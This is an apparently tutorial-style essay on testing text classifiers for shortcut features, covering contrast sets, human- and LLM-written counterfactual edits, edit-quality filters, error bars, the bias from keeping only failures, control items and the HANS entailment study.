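Changing only the intended feature is difficult in ordinary language. "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and its control, "I thought the plane would be awful, and it was", differ in "but" as well as in "wasn't". A classifier might have learned that "but" after a complaint usually introduces something good, and label the first sentence without using "wasn't". Changing only "wasn't" gives "but it was", which hardly anyone would write. Adding a third sentence, "I thought the plane would be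 awful, but it was worse", works better. This sentence keeps "but" and is still negative, so a classifier that relies on "but" should get it wrong.

### Three kinds of edit

If an edit preserves the correct label but changes the classifier's answer, as in a failed CheckList invariance test, at least one of the two answers is wrong, unless the tester accepts more than one label. If an edit changes the correct label, at least one answer is wrong when the classifier gives the same answer both times.

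A prediction-flipping edit is a change to a text, chosen because it changes the classifier's answer. It may or may not change the correct label too. If changing "The soup was superb" to "The soup was dreadful" flips a classifier's answer from "positive" to "negative", both answers are correct. Such an edit helps explain what the classifier responds to, but it reveals an error only if someone separately works out the correct label of the new text.

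Papers often call all of these edits "counterfactuals", so it's worth checking which kind a paper means before comparing its numbers with another's.

### Edits written by people

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the people who build a dataset also make small edits to some of its test items, usually changing the correct label. The edited versions of an item form a contrast set. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and estimate that one person can write about 1,000 items in a week. Models' accuracy was up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the original test items.

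Small edits are useful here because they keep the accidental word patterns of the original dataset. In SNLI, for example, the word "cat" almost never appears in entailment pairs. If an edit turns a contradiction about a cat into an entailment but keeps the word "cat", a classifier that relies on this pattern would be misled.

Gardner and colleagues also advise against watching a classifier's answers while writing the edits, because the items would then reflect that classifier's quirks. They allow trying a few edits first to see which phenomena are worth the effort. The advice against watching answers matters even more when testing for a shared weakness, because the items have to be fair to a second classifier.

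A classifier counts as consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every item in the set right. A classifier that gets each of four items right 90% of the time, independently, is consistent on only about 66% of such sets. That percentage falls as sets get larger, so scores from sets of different sizes aren't comparable. Even a perfect score doesn't prove much, since nobody can write and label every close variant of a sentence.

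Edits described as "small" can also be fairly large. In one of their IMDB examples, a review says that a director's effort adds up to "so very little". In the edited version, the effort comes "to fruition", the premise goes from "promising" to "perfect", the gags go from "copious" to "hilarious", and a failed connection with the audience becomes a deep one. This is a good test of whether a classifier can detect a change of opinion, but if its prediction changes, at least four edits could be the reason.

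Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had online workers edit texts so that their labels changed, mainly to create extra training data. For IMDB, the workers had to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. For SNLI, they could change only the hypothesis sentence in some tasks and only the premise in others. The researchers read all the revised reviews and rejected about 2%. Three other workers checked each revised SNLI pair, and about 9% of the data was lost.

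A Bi-LSTM (an older type of neural network) trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly and 55.7% of the revised ones. BERT's accuracy fell less on the revised reviews, but it fell by more than 30 percentage points on SNLI pairs with revised premises.

Two workers edited each review, and they often changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues found that, on average, both workers had changed 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them had changed. This share fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest, so a long review probably has no single minimal edit.

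*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) represents a text by robust features, which determine the label, and spurious features, which only correlate with it. An edit changes these features by z = [z_r, z_s], and the ideal label-changing edit leaves the spurious features unchanged (z_s = 0). In practice, workers may change only a few of the robust features because they fall back on simple patterns. This is a problem for training, since the classifier learns from only those few, but it is closer to an advantage when testing a single feature.

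Similarly, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits are too simplistic to make good training data, and report that their looser rewrites sometimes trained sentiment classifiers better than human edits did. A tester who reuses training edits as test items may therefore get edits chosen for changing more of the sentence, when the test needs edits that change only the intended feature.

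In 2017, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues organised a shared task, *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*, to test how well language systems handle data unlike their training data (*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*). Some teams built systems, and others wrote minimal pairs meant to make a system succeed on one sentence and fail on the other. These pairs need correct labels, like a contrast set, but their writers are trying to make a system fail, an approach Gardner and colleagues prefer to avoid.

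### Edits written by software

Polyjuice, from 2021, is a GPT-2 language model that Wu and others fine-tuned on existing sets of edited sentences. The user chooses a type of edit. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight types, including negation, changed quantifiers, insertions, deletions and shuffled phrases. The user can also mark where the edit should go. When *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) tried this, some of the output contained leftover markers, which had to be removed before anyone could rate it.

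Polyjuice edits sentences without targeting a particular label or using the classifier, so a person has to label the results. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), its edits explain a classifier only if someone keeps those that change that classifier's answer the most. The sentences can therefore serve as neutral test material until they are filtered this way, which makes them evidence about one classifier.

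MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, introduced, looks for prediction-flipping edits from the start. It works in two stages:

1. It hides the words that most affect the classifier's answer and trains a language model, T5, to fill the gaps in a way that fits a given label.
2. For a new text, it hides some of the influential words and asks T5 to fill the gaps for the opposite label. It tries hiding more or fewer words, and stops when the classifier's answer flips.

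On IMDB, MiCE flipped a RoBERTa classifier's answer for all 5,000 reviews it tried, changing about 17% of the words on average. In one case it changed only the score at the end of an enthusiastic review, from 7/10 to 4/10, which flipped the answer from "positive" to "negative". Ross and colleagues then looked at 902 reviews that MiCE had flipped with very small edits and found that ratings were among the words it changed unusually often.

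This is good evidence that the classifier relies on ratings. It is less clear whether "negative" is a mistake. The IMDB dataset counts 4 out of 10 as negative, so the review would be labeled negative under that rule even though every sentence is full of praise.

*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) describes FIZLE, which replaces the specially trained editor with a prompt. One version prompts a large language model to change the label with as few edits as possible. Another first prompts the model to list the words responsible for the classifier's answer, then to edit only some of those words. Both steps are guesses, because the language model is given the classifier's answer but not how the classifier reached it.

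FIZLE also produces "contrast sets", but unlike Gardner's, its prompt asks for a harder version of the text with the *same* label. With GPT-4o as the generator, a DistilBERT classifier got 95.4% of the rewritten IMDB reviews right, compared with 93.35% of the originals, so the rewrites were slightly easier. With Llama 2 13B as the generator, DistilBERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 86.25% to 48.6%. Nobody had checked whether the rewrites kept their original labels, so the drop may come from Llama 2 changing many of them rather than from a serious weakness in the classifier.

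iFlip goes back to the classifier after each attempt. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, have a language model edit a text and run the result through the classifier. If the answer hasn't flipped, the language model tries again with some feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, a written critique, or a combination. The loop stops at the first flip. With Llama 3.3 70B and combined feedback, iFlip flipped BERT's answer for every IMDB review and for 97.5% of news articles, but for only 59.2% of SNLI pairs when it edited the premise. The paper calls an edit "valid" if it produces the target answer, which says nothing about the correct label.

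| Method | Who or what writes the edit | What the edit is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast sets | The dataset's authors | Usually the correct label |
| Counterfactually augmented data | Online workers | The correct label |
| Build It Break It | Competing teams | Whether a system answers correctly |
| Polyjuice | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Whatever the user selects, with no target label |
| MiCE | T5, guided by the classifier | The classifier's answer |
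| FIZLE explanations | A prompted language model | The classifier's answer |
| FIZLE "contrast sets" | A prompted language model | The difficulty, but not the correct label |
| iFlip | A language model with feedback | The classifier's answer |

### Checking an edit

The simplest check is edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the number of words in the original makes long and short texts comparable. The plane sentence has ten words, so changing "plane" to "train" gives 1/10 = 0.1, and changing "but it wasn't" to "and it was" gives 0.2.

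Edit distance is useful for catching rewrites that are far too large. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' IMDB test, Polyjuice flipped 96.9% of the classifier's answers, but its average edit distance was 0.88, meaning it had replaced most of each review.

A second measure compares the meaning of the original and edited texts. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is how similar the two lists are. Polyjuice scored only 0.25. A high score is less informative, because a positive and a negative review can score as similar if they are about the same film. On IMDB, iFlip's edits with Llama 3.3 had an average similarity of 0.90 and flipped the classifier's answer every time.

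For label-preserving edits, Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, use an entailment classifier in both directions:

score = min(P(original entails edit), P(edit entails original))

Checking entailment in only one direction can miss a change in meaning. "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak" entails "The plot was weak", but the shorter sentence loses the praise. Checking the reverse direction reveals the loss, because a weak plot doesn't imply superb acting.

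They check fluency with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and reject an edit if

log(perplexity of edit / perplexity of original) > 0.3

which allows an increase of about 35%. Without a fluency check, a classifier may fail because the edit has produced broken English.

When Chen and Besenk deleted influential words from SST-2 sentences, DistilBERT changed its answer in 17.57% of cases, but the edit also passed both filters in only 1.71% of cases. People who checked the edits separately thought that 94.7% of those that passed the entailment filter had kept their label. The filter also discarded many valid edits, as people thought that 66 of the 108 it rejected had kept their label.

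Some of the accepted edits are still hard to defend. An edit needed an entailment score of only 0.08, and Chen and Besenk's examples of equivalent sentences include "It provides a fresh perspective" and a version in which the perspective is "fresh, albeit terrible", a pair that scored 0.65. A sentiment classifier could reasonably label the second sentence negative.

Like a judge model, the filter may share the weakness under test. If it relies on word overlap, it will accept the judge and lawyer sentences as equivalent.

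None of these measures confirms that the suspected feature is gone. A short program can check for a word or a word count, but a person has to check for something like sarcasm. People also have to look for unplanned changes. They should first label each version on its own, then compare the two side by side.

### Small edits that change too much

Edit distance counts changed words, but some words affect meaning far more than others. For example, the premise "The pilot and the cook thanked the nurse" entails the hypothesis sentence "The pilot thanked the nurse". Adding "only" to the start of the hypothesis sentence makes it contradict the premise, because it then means that nobody else thanked the nurse.

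One of Kaushik and colleagues' examples does this to a film review. The original calls the world of Atlantis fantastic, and the revised version says it is "supposed to be fantastic". The word "fantastic" remains but now describes an unmet expectation, which is the reverse of the plane sentence.

A short edit can also bring in a second suspicious feature. In another of their examples, "one of the worst ever scenes" becomes "one of the wildest", and the rating goes from 3 to 8 stars out of 10. If a classifier's answer changes, it may be responding to the new adjective or to the new rating, as MiCE's classifier apparently did.

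The tester can separate the two by undoing one change at a time:

| | 3 stars | 8 stars |
|---|---|---|
| "worst" | Original | Only the rating changed |
| "wildest" | Only the adjective changed | Both changed |

If the answer changes whenever the rating does, regardless of the adjective, the rating is responsible. The two mixed versions can help explain the answer, but they shouldn't count towards a failure rate because they have no obvious correct label. Ross and colleagues describe a similar, strict definition of minimality, in which an edit is minimal if no part of it would flip the answer by itself. MiCE can't guarantee this because searching for such edits would take too long.

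Some edits change the feature and the label together, which can hide a shortcut. For a premise about an older man with glasses, one SNLI edit changes "The man has no glasses" (contradiction) to "The man wears glasses" (entailment). A classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "no" can get both right. To expose that shortcut, the edit must keep "no" and change the label, or remove "no" and keep the label.

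### UNMASK from start to finish

UNMASK, the pipeline of Ravuru and Srivastava, takes the second route.

GPT-4o read 5,000 MNLI training pairs, 40 at a time and without their labels, and proposed rules in code that detect patterns in the pairs. One rule returns true if the two sentences share more than two different words. Another checks whether the hypothesis sentence contains words from a fixed list of negations. Qwen3-32B reviewed the code and GPT-4o repaired it. Removing faulty rules and duplicates left 172 of the 625 proposals.

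To screen the rules, the researchers used Fisher's exact test to check whether each label was more common among pairs with a rule's feature than chance would explain. With 172 rules and three labels, there were more than 500 combinations to test, and some would look significant by luck, so they applied a standard correction. The odds of the label also had to be at least 1.5 times as high with the feature as without it, and the result had to hold on the 30% of pairs they had set aside. They then kept ten rules that scored well on strength, frequency and accuracy of prediction.

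Ravuru and Srivastava next looked at pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as pairs with a negation word that aren't contradictions. If BERT answers "contradiction" more often for these than for pairs without a negation word, it may be relying on the word. All ten features passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa.

GPT-4o edited each pair, given its correct label and the features to remove, and was instructed not to just swap in a near-synonym. Code checked that the feature was gone, and Qwen3-32B then labelled the edited pair without seeing the intended label. If the feature remained or the labels didn't match, GPT-4o tried again with feedback and a record of its earlier attempts.

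**Measuring the shift.** For each accepted edit,

Δp = p(shortcut label | edited pair) − p(shortcut label | original pair)

If removing a negation word lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.80 to 0.65, Δp is −0.15, or −15 percentage points. The predicted label is still "contradiction", so counting changed labels would miss the effect. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a feature as confirmed if the average probability fell by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test was significant at the 1% level.

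### What BERT and RoBERTa relied on

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The verdicts were the same in all three training runs of each model. The shifts below are averages over the three runs, apparently for BERT.

| Feature | Shortcut label | Shift in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
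| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all different words shared | Entailment | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis sentence over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis sentence | Contradiction | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
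| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis sentence | Contradiction | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis sentence | Contradiction | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis sentence | Contradiction | −7.4 | No | No |

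The first three rows are versions of word overlap and most of the others involve negation, so these are clearly not ten separate weaknesses. When several features occurred in one pair, GPT-4o removed them together, and the whole shift was counted toward each one. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each figure is therefore an upper limit. On a dataset of toxic comments, they also tried removing one feature while keeping the others, and with BERT, one of ten features no longer passed.

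The feature in the last row had the strongest association with its label in the data, with odds ten times as high, and its average shift is about as large as those of some confirmed features. But the test used only 27 edited pairs, and the researchers estimate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They take the result as a sign that neither classifier uses the feature. It seems safer to conclude that the feature wasn't tested well enough.

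RoBERTa's three extra "No" results are more convincing, because both classifiers were tested on the same edited pairs, so poor edits can't easily explain why only BERT was affected. Calling RoBERTa "immune", as the paper does, is still too strong. In the run for which the paper reports statistics, one of the three features had practically no effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91), but the other two, with 75 and 47 pairs, had p-values of 0.10 and 0.17, so a small effect is still possible. Comparing the two classifiers' shifts pair by pair would test the difference more directly.

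A "Yes" for both classifiers doesn't mean they fail equally often either. The same paper reports accuracy on HANS, the test set with the judge and the lawyer. On its non-entailment items with complete word overlap, BERT got 9.5% right and RoBERTa 80.5%. UNMASK had confirmed that both rely on overlap, but evidently RoBERTa's reliance is usually too weak to decide the answer when the roles are swapped.

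### How far the edits can be trusted

One graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept their label and 98 lost the intended feature. Labels were kept in 49 of the 50 edits from the dataset of toxic comments and 45 of the 50 entailment edits. With a sample that small, the true share for entailment could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The five doubtful entailment edits softened the original, for example by changing "never" to "rarely", and a more lenient reviewer might have accepted them all.

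Even a few such edits could matter when the shifts are this small. Suppose 10% of the edits turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the classifier correctly lowers its probability of "contradiction" by 80 points for those and doesn't react to the rest. The average shift would be −8 points, about what UNMASK found for negation words, even if the classifier used no shortcut. This is close to a worst case, since "rarely" is far from neutral in most sentences. Changed labels are also an unlikely explanation for the three features where only BERT reacted, because RoBERTa should have reacted to them too. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the features that both classifiers share, so a larger audit of those would be worthwhile.

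A rule can also miss part of what it is meant to detect. In an example about Nepal from Ravuru and Srivastava, the original hypothesis sentence claims that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot use" the form because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because its list of negation words contains "can't" but not "cannot". It would also miss a "No" at the start of a sentence because it matches only lower-case words. If BERT relies on negation in general, such edits make that reliance look weaker than it is.

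Word overlap has the opposite problem, because a small edit can't remove it. Take the premise "The nurse thanked the pilot and the cook" and the hypothesis sentence "The nurse thanked the pilot." To get down to two or fewer shared words, an editor might write "A medical worker expressed gratitude to an aviator." The label is still entailment, but every word is new and some are rarer. If BERT becomes less sure of "entailment", the cause may be the reduced overlap, or BERT may not have learned that pilots are aviators. The pipeline has no control for this. One option would be to make equally large rewrites that keep three or more shared words and measure how much the probability of "entailment" falls.

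### The missing sentiment shortcuts

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on BERT classifiers for SST-2 and IMDB. It found ten features for each dataset, all of them lists of words or phrases such as "awful", "horrible" and "terrible". Only five of the SST-2 features and eight of the IMDB features occurred often enough to test. UNMASK confirmed none of the 13, and the average shifts were −0.26 and −0.67 points. This part of the study used one training run and didn't test RoBERTa, and the human audit didn't include sentiment edits.

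The researchers had expected this, reasoning that sentiment words are the normal way to express the label rather than a shortcut. That is reasonable, but review length could also explain the IMDB result, since a review of over 200 words contains plenty of other evidence and losing one word hardly matters.

UNMASK tests whether a classifier still labels a negative review as negative after "awful" is removed. The plane hypothesis is about sentences that contain "awful" when the writer isn't complaining. A classifier could pass the first test and fail the second, so UNMASK can't establish that BERT handles the plane sentence correctly.

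It would also be hard to test the plane hypothesis directly with UNMASK, because every feature has to be a rule that a program can check. A program can find "awful" followed by "but it wasn't", but not every way of reversing an expectation, such as "No such night came" in the hostel example. For features like that, a person still has to read both versions and decide what changed.

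## What a failure rate shows about one classifier

Suppose a tester writes 200 sentences in which someone expects something awful and turns out to be wrong, and the first classifier answers "negative" to 120 of them. That is a failure rate of 60%. By itself, it shows only that the classifier does badly on these 200 sentences. To conclude that the classifier goes by the bad word and ignores the reversal, the tester needs five premises:

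1. The items have the feature named in the failure hypothesis.
2. Their gold labels are right.
3. The classifier fails on them, and would fail on other items written from the same hypothesis.
4. It fails much less often on matched control items.
5. No rival feature explains the gap.

Each premise is open to an objection, and each objection has a check.

| Premise | Objection | Check |
|---|---|---|
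| Feature | Some items lack it, or contain a clue that gives the answer away | A program for word patterns, a human reader for the rest |
| Labels | Some "failures" are wrong gold labels | Blind human labels, collected before the run |
| Failure | The items are near-copies, or the tester kept them because the classifier failed | More varied wording, a realistic margin of error, no filtering |
| Controls | The classifier is bad at all sentences of this kind | Controls with the same vocabulary, length and style |
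| Rivals | The test items share something else that causes the errors | New items that have one feature without the other |

### How precise the 60% is

Another 200 sentences from the same hypothesis would give a slightly different failure rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of questions. If the items are independent, the standard error of a failure rate p from n items is

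SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035

and the 95% range is 1.96 standard errors either way. That gives 60% plus or minus 6.8 points.

But suppose the 200 sentences come from 10 templates, with 20 sentences each. A classifier that gets "I was sure the hotel would be dreadful, but it wasn't" wrong will probably also get it wrong with "hostel" in place of "hotel", so the second sentence adds little information. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. When the groups are of equal size, the formula comes to

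clustered SE = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two items from the same template. If ρ is 0.3, the multiplier is √(1 + 19 × 0.3) = √6.7, or about 2.6. The margin grows to 17.6 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 78%. The 200 sentences are worth about 30 independent ones.

| Templates | Sentences per template | Total | Margin of error at 60% |
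|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6.8 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | ±10.1 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | ±17.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ±16.8 points |

Writing five times as many sentences from the same ten templates reduces the margin of error by less than a point, so extra time is better spent writing more templates. The 17.6-point margin is itself slightly too small, because the multiplier of 1.96 is too low for only ten groups. The usual correction raises the margin to about 20 points.

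The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and a tester would have to estimate the actual value from the results. In Miller's examples, clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on another.

### Keeping only the failures

Some testers generate many sentences and keep only those the classifier gets wrong. The failure rate on those sentences is then 100%, however accurate the classifier is.

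The distortion can be large. For the well-known entailment dataset *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to write hypothesis sentences that would fool a classifier. In the first round, the classifier was a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. The workers saw its probabilities after each attempt and had up to five tries per premise. For 18.33% of the sentences they wrote, BERT was wrong and other people confirmed the intended label. The first-round test set contains only such sentences, so BERT's accuracy on it is 0.0%. A RoBERTa model trained on the same two datasets scored 47.6%.

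The same BERT model therefore has a failure rate of 18% if the discarded sentences count and 100% if they don't. Even the 18% doesn't estimate how often the model fails on ordinary text, because the writers were trying to fool it.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that if a classifier makes any errors, anyone can build a test on which it scores zero. Because people disagree about some labels, anyone could build such a test for a careful human too. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these tests are meaningless as measures of ability. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, likewise argue that such tests guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities that researchers want to measure.

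Filtering can also make a false hypothesis look true. Suppose a sentiment classifier gets 10% of sentences wrong, whatever their topic, and a tester believes that it has trouble with food. The tester generates 1,000 sentences about food and keeps only the 100 that the classifier gets wrong. The hypothesis then looks confirmed, because every remaining sentence mentions food and the classifier fails on all of them. Counting the 900 discarded sentences shows that the classifier fails on food no more often than on anything else, and filtering sentences about trains would have produced the same result.

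Milder filters cause the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the items that simple classifiers could get right using one model's internal representations. Most of the 18 models they tested had scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Scores fell especially far for models built on the same pretrained network as the filter. Annotators had also disagreed more often on the items that remained, so filtering weakens the premise that the labels are correct as well.

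Some newer benchmarks keep only the questions that few models in a panel solve. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score on the remaining questions. The vote matters only when the rest of the panel is exactly at the threshold, where a question is kept only if the model fails it. On a set of coding tasks, voting lowered a model's score by about 4 points in a panel of eight and 0.4 points in a panel of 96. With a panel of eight, models still lost 1.24 points when Li scored their answers to a differently worded version of the tasks. Filtering with one prompt and measuring with another therefore reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

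*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gives an example using legal multiple-choice questions. The researchers filtered the questions until Haiku 4.5, shown only the options, could answer just 20.4% of them correctly. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, answered 51.5% correctly under the same conditions, so the low score was mostly specific to Haiku 4.5.

Filtering is still useful for finding a hypothesis, as in AdaTest's loop. Once the tester has one, they have to measure the failure rate on new sentences and include all of them in the calculation.

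### What control items rule out

Two kinds of control item address different objections. In the first kind, the suspected shortcut gives the right answer. The second kind lacks the suspected feature but otherwise resembles the test items. The table shows how four classifiers with different tendencies would label the plane sentence and one control of each kind.

| The classifier's habit | "...would be awful, but it wasn't" | "...would be awful, and it was" | "...would be full, but it wasn't" |
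|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by strongly negative words | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Guesses when the topic is planes | Often wrong | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| Answers "negative" to anything that starts "I thought" | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Treats "wasn't" as a bad sign | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The "and it was" control detects the guesser but not the last two, which can be detected only with the control that has no strongly negative word. A tester who used only the "and it was" control could easily attribute the failures to the wrong habit.

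The gap between the failure rates on test and control items is better evidence than the test failure rate alone. If the classifier fails on 60% of the test items and 10% of the controls, the gap is 50 points. If it fails on 45% of the controls instead, the gap is only 15 points, which could be chance with ten templates.

The fifth premise is the weakest, because nobody can list every rival feature. Paired edits like those of Ravuru and Srivastava reduce the number of rivals, since each sentence serves as its own control. The tester can rule out the remaining rivals only if someone has thought of them.

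### HANS as a full case

HANS, the test set with the judge and the lawyer, is probably the best-known attempt to meet all five premises. The four classifiers it tested all date from 2018 or earlier, and newer models score higher. Bowman warns against treating such results as current. In a random sample of ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed pretrained models, none studied a model released after summer 2019.

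McCoy and colleagues started with three failure hypotheses, which they call heuristics. Under each heuristic, the classifier answers "entailment" because of how the hypothesis sentence reuses the premise's words. They also counted how many MNLI training pairs support and contradict each heuristic.

| Heuristic: a premise entails... | Pair where it fails | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
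| Lexical overlap: any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent: any complete unit of its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

The heuristics are nested, so the first row includes the second and the second includes the third. A classifier that followed the lexical overlap heuristic would get 89% of those 2,419 pairs right. The 261 exceptions are less than 0.1% of the training set, so training does little to push a classifier toward a better rule. Of these exceptions, 133 have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A classifier could learn a separate rule for those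 and keep the heuristic for everything else.

To test whether classifiers use these shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates per heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all.

The templates guarantee the overlap, so the first premise holds. McCoy and colleagues also guarded against several rival explanations in advance. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, to avoid hypothesis sentences like "The book read the student". Some pairs depend on a verb's grammar. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a classifier trained only on examples of "believed" with a person as its object might get this wrong because it had not learned that a clause can follow the verb. They therefore used only verbs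 that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each of the relevant constructions.

People labeled a sample of the pairs to check whether the pairs were simply too hard. Three linguists who didn't know the project averaged 97% accuracy, and 95 online workers averaged 76%, where guessing would give 50%. The workers made many errors, but they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%). The classifiers' errors were far more lopsided, as the table of accuracies shows.

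| Classifier | Entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Not entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 99% / 100% / 97% | 1% / 2% / 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 98% / 100% / 99% | 1% / 2% / 1% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical tree) | 96% / 96% / 93% | 2% / 6% / 11% |
| BERT | 95% / 99% / 98% | 16% / 4% / 16% |

The gap between test and control items is more than 75 points in every case, far more than wrong labels or an unlucky choice of nouns could explain.

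But all the controls in HANS are of the first kind. A classifier that answered "entailment" to any short, odd sentence about judges and lawyers would get much the same scores. Ruling this out requires pairs with less overlap, which Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) provide in *Looking at the Overlooked*. They took human-written pairs from SNLI, sorted them by the share of the hypothesis sentence's words that also occur in the premise, and tested a BERT model trained on MNLI.

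| Words shared with the premise | Accuracy, entailed | Accuracy, not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Some, but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |

Two results support the overlap hypothesis. The weakness also appears in ordinary captions, so the HANS templates didn't create it. When few words overlap, BERT makes the opposite error and misses entailments, so it has no general preference for "entailment".

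### Hypotheses that are too coarse

The same table is also evidence against a looser version of the hypothesis, that false "entailment" answers increase steadily with overlap. Most of these errors disappear once the hypothesis sentence has a single word that isn't in the premise. Part of the reason may be that the new word often reveals the answer. In one of Rajaee and colleagues' examples, the premise has two men in wheelchairs and the hypothesis sentence has two women. BERT can label that pair correctly without understanding who did what, so the top two rows differ in more than overlap.

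BERT's 16% on lexical overlap in HANS hides a different problem. It is an average over five constructions with very different results.

| Construction | Pair that is not entailed | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | 0% |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | 0% |
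| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw." / "The banker called the tourists." | 18% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | 25% |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." / "The presidents saw the tourists." | 39% |

If BERT answered "entailment" whenever all the words overlapped, it would score 0% in every row. The hypothesis holds for swaps and passives but is too broad for the other three constructions.

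Much of BERT's 39% score on conjunctions may reflect a lower tendency to answer "entailment" when the premise contains "and", rather than partial understanding of conjunctions. On the controls, where "entailment" is correct, BERT scored 77% for conjunctions and 98% to 100% for the other four constructions. So it rejected 39% of the conjunction pairs it should have rejected and 23% of those it should have accepted.

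The results differ even more among the constituent pairs. Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time but never rejected "The lawyer danced". A failure hypothesis about clauses in general would not predict this difference.

A narrower failure hypothesis might be that BERT is most easily misled when the hypothesis sentence repeats nearly the whole premise. Swaps and passives have two people in the premise, and the hypothesis sentence mentions both, while the other three constructions have a third person whom it leaves out. A tester could check this by adding a third person to the premise of a swap, as in "The judge near the doctor called the lawyer," and keeping "The lawyer called the judge" as the hypothesis sentence.

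The uneven results also widen the margin of error. With 5,000 independent items, the 16% would be accurate to within 1 point. But an estimate of how BERT handles misleading overlap in general is based on only five constructions, and their spread gives a margin of about 15 points.

### Missing training data or inability

Strong evidence that a classifier has a weakness does not show whether it lacked suitable training data or is unable to learn the distinction. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) try to tell which by training the classifier further on a few of the difficult items and testing it on the rest. If it quickly improves, that suggests the original training data lacked such items. They also measure its accuracy on the original test. If that falls, the new items conflict with the old data in some way, perhaps because the labels occur in different proportions.

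They tried this with DA and ESIM on the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. With only 100 examples, ESIM recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy on the items ending in "and true is true" or "and false is not true". Neither classifier improved much on misspelt words or on very long premises, although ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on the long premises.

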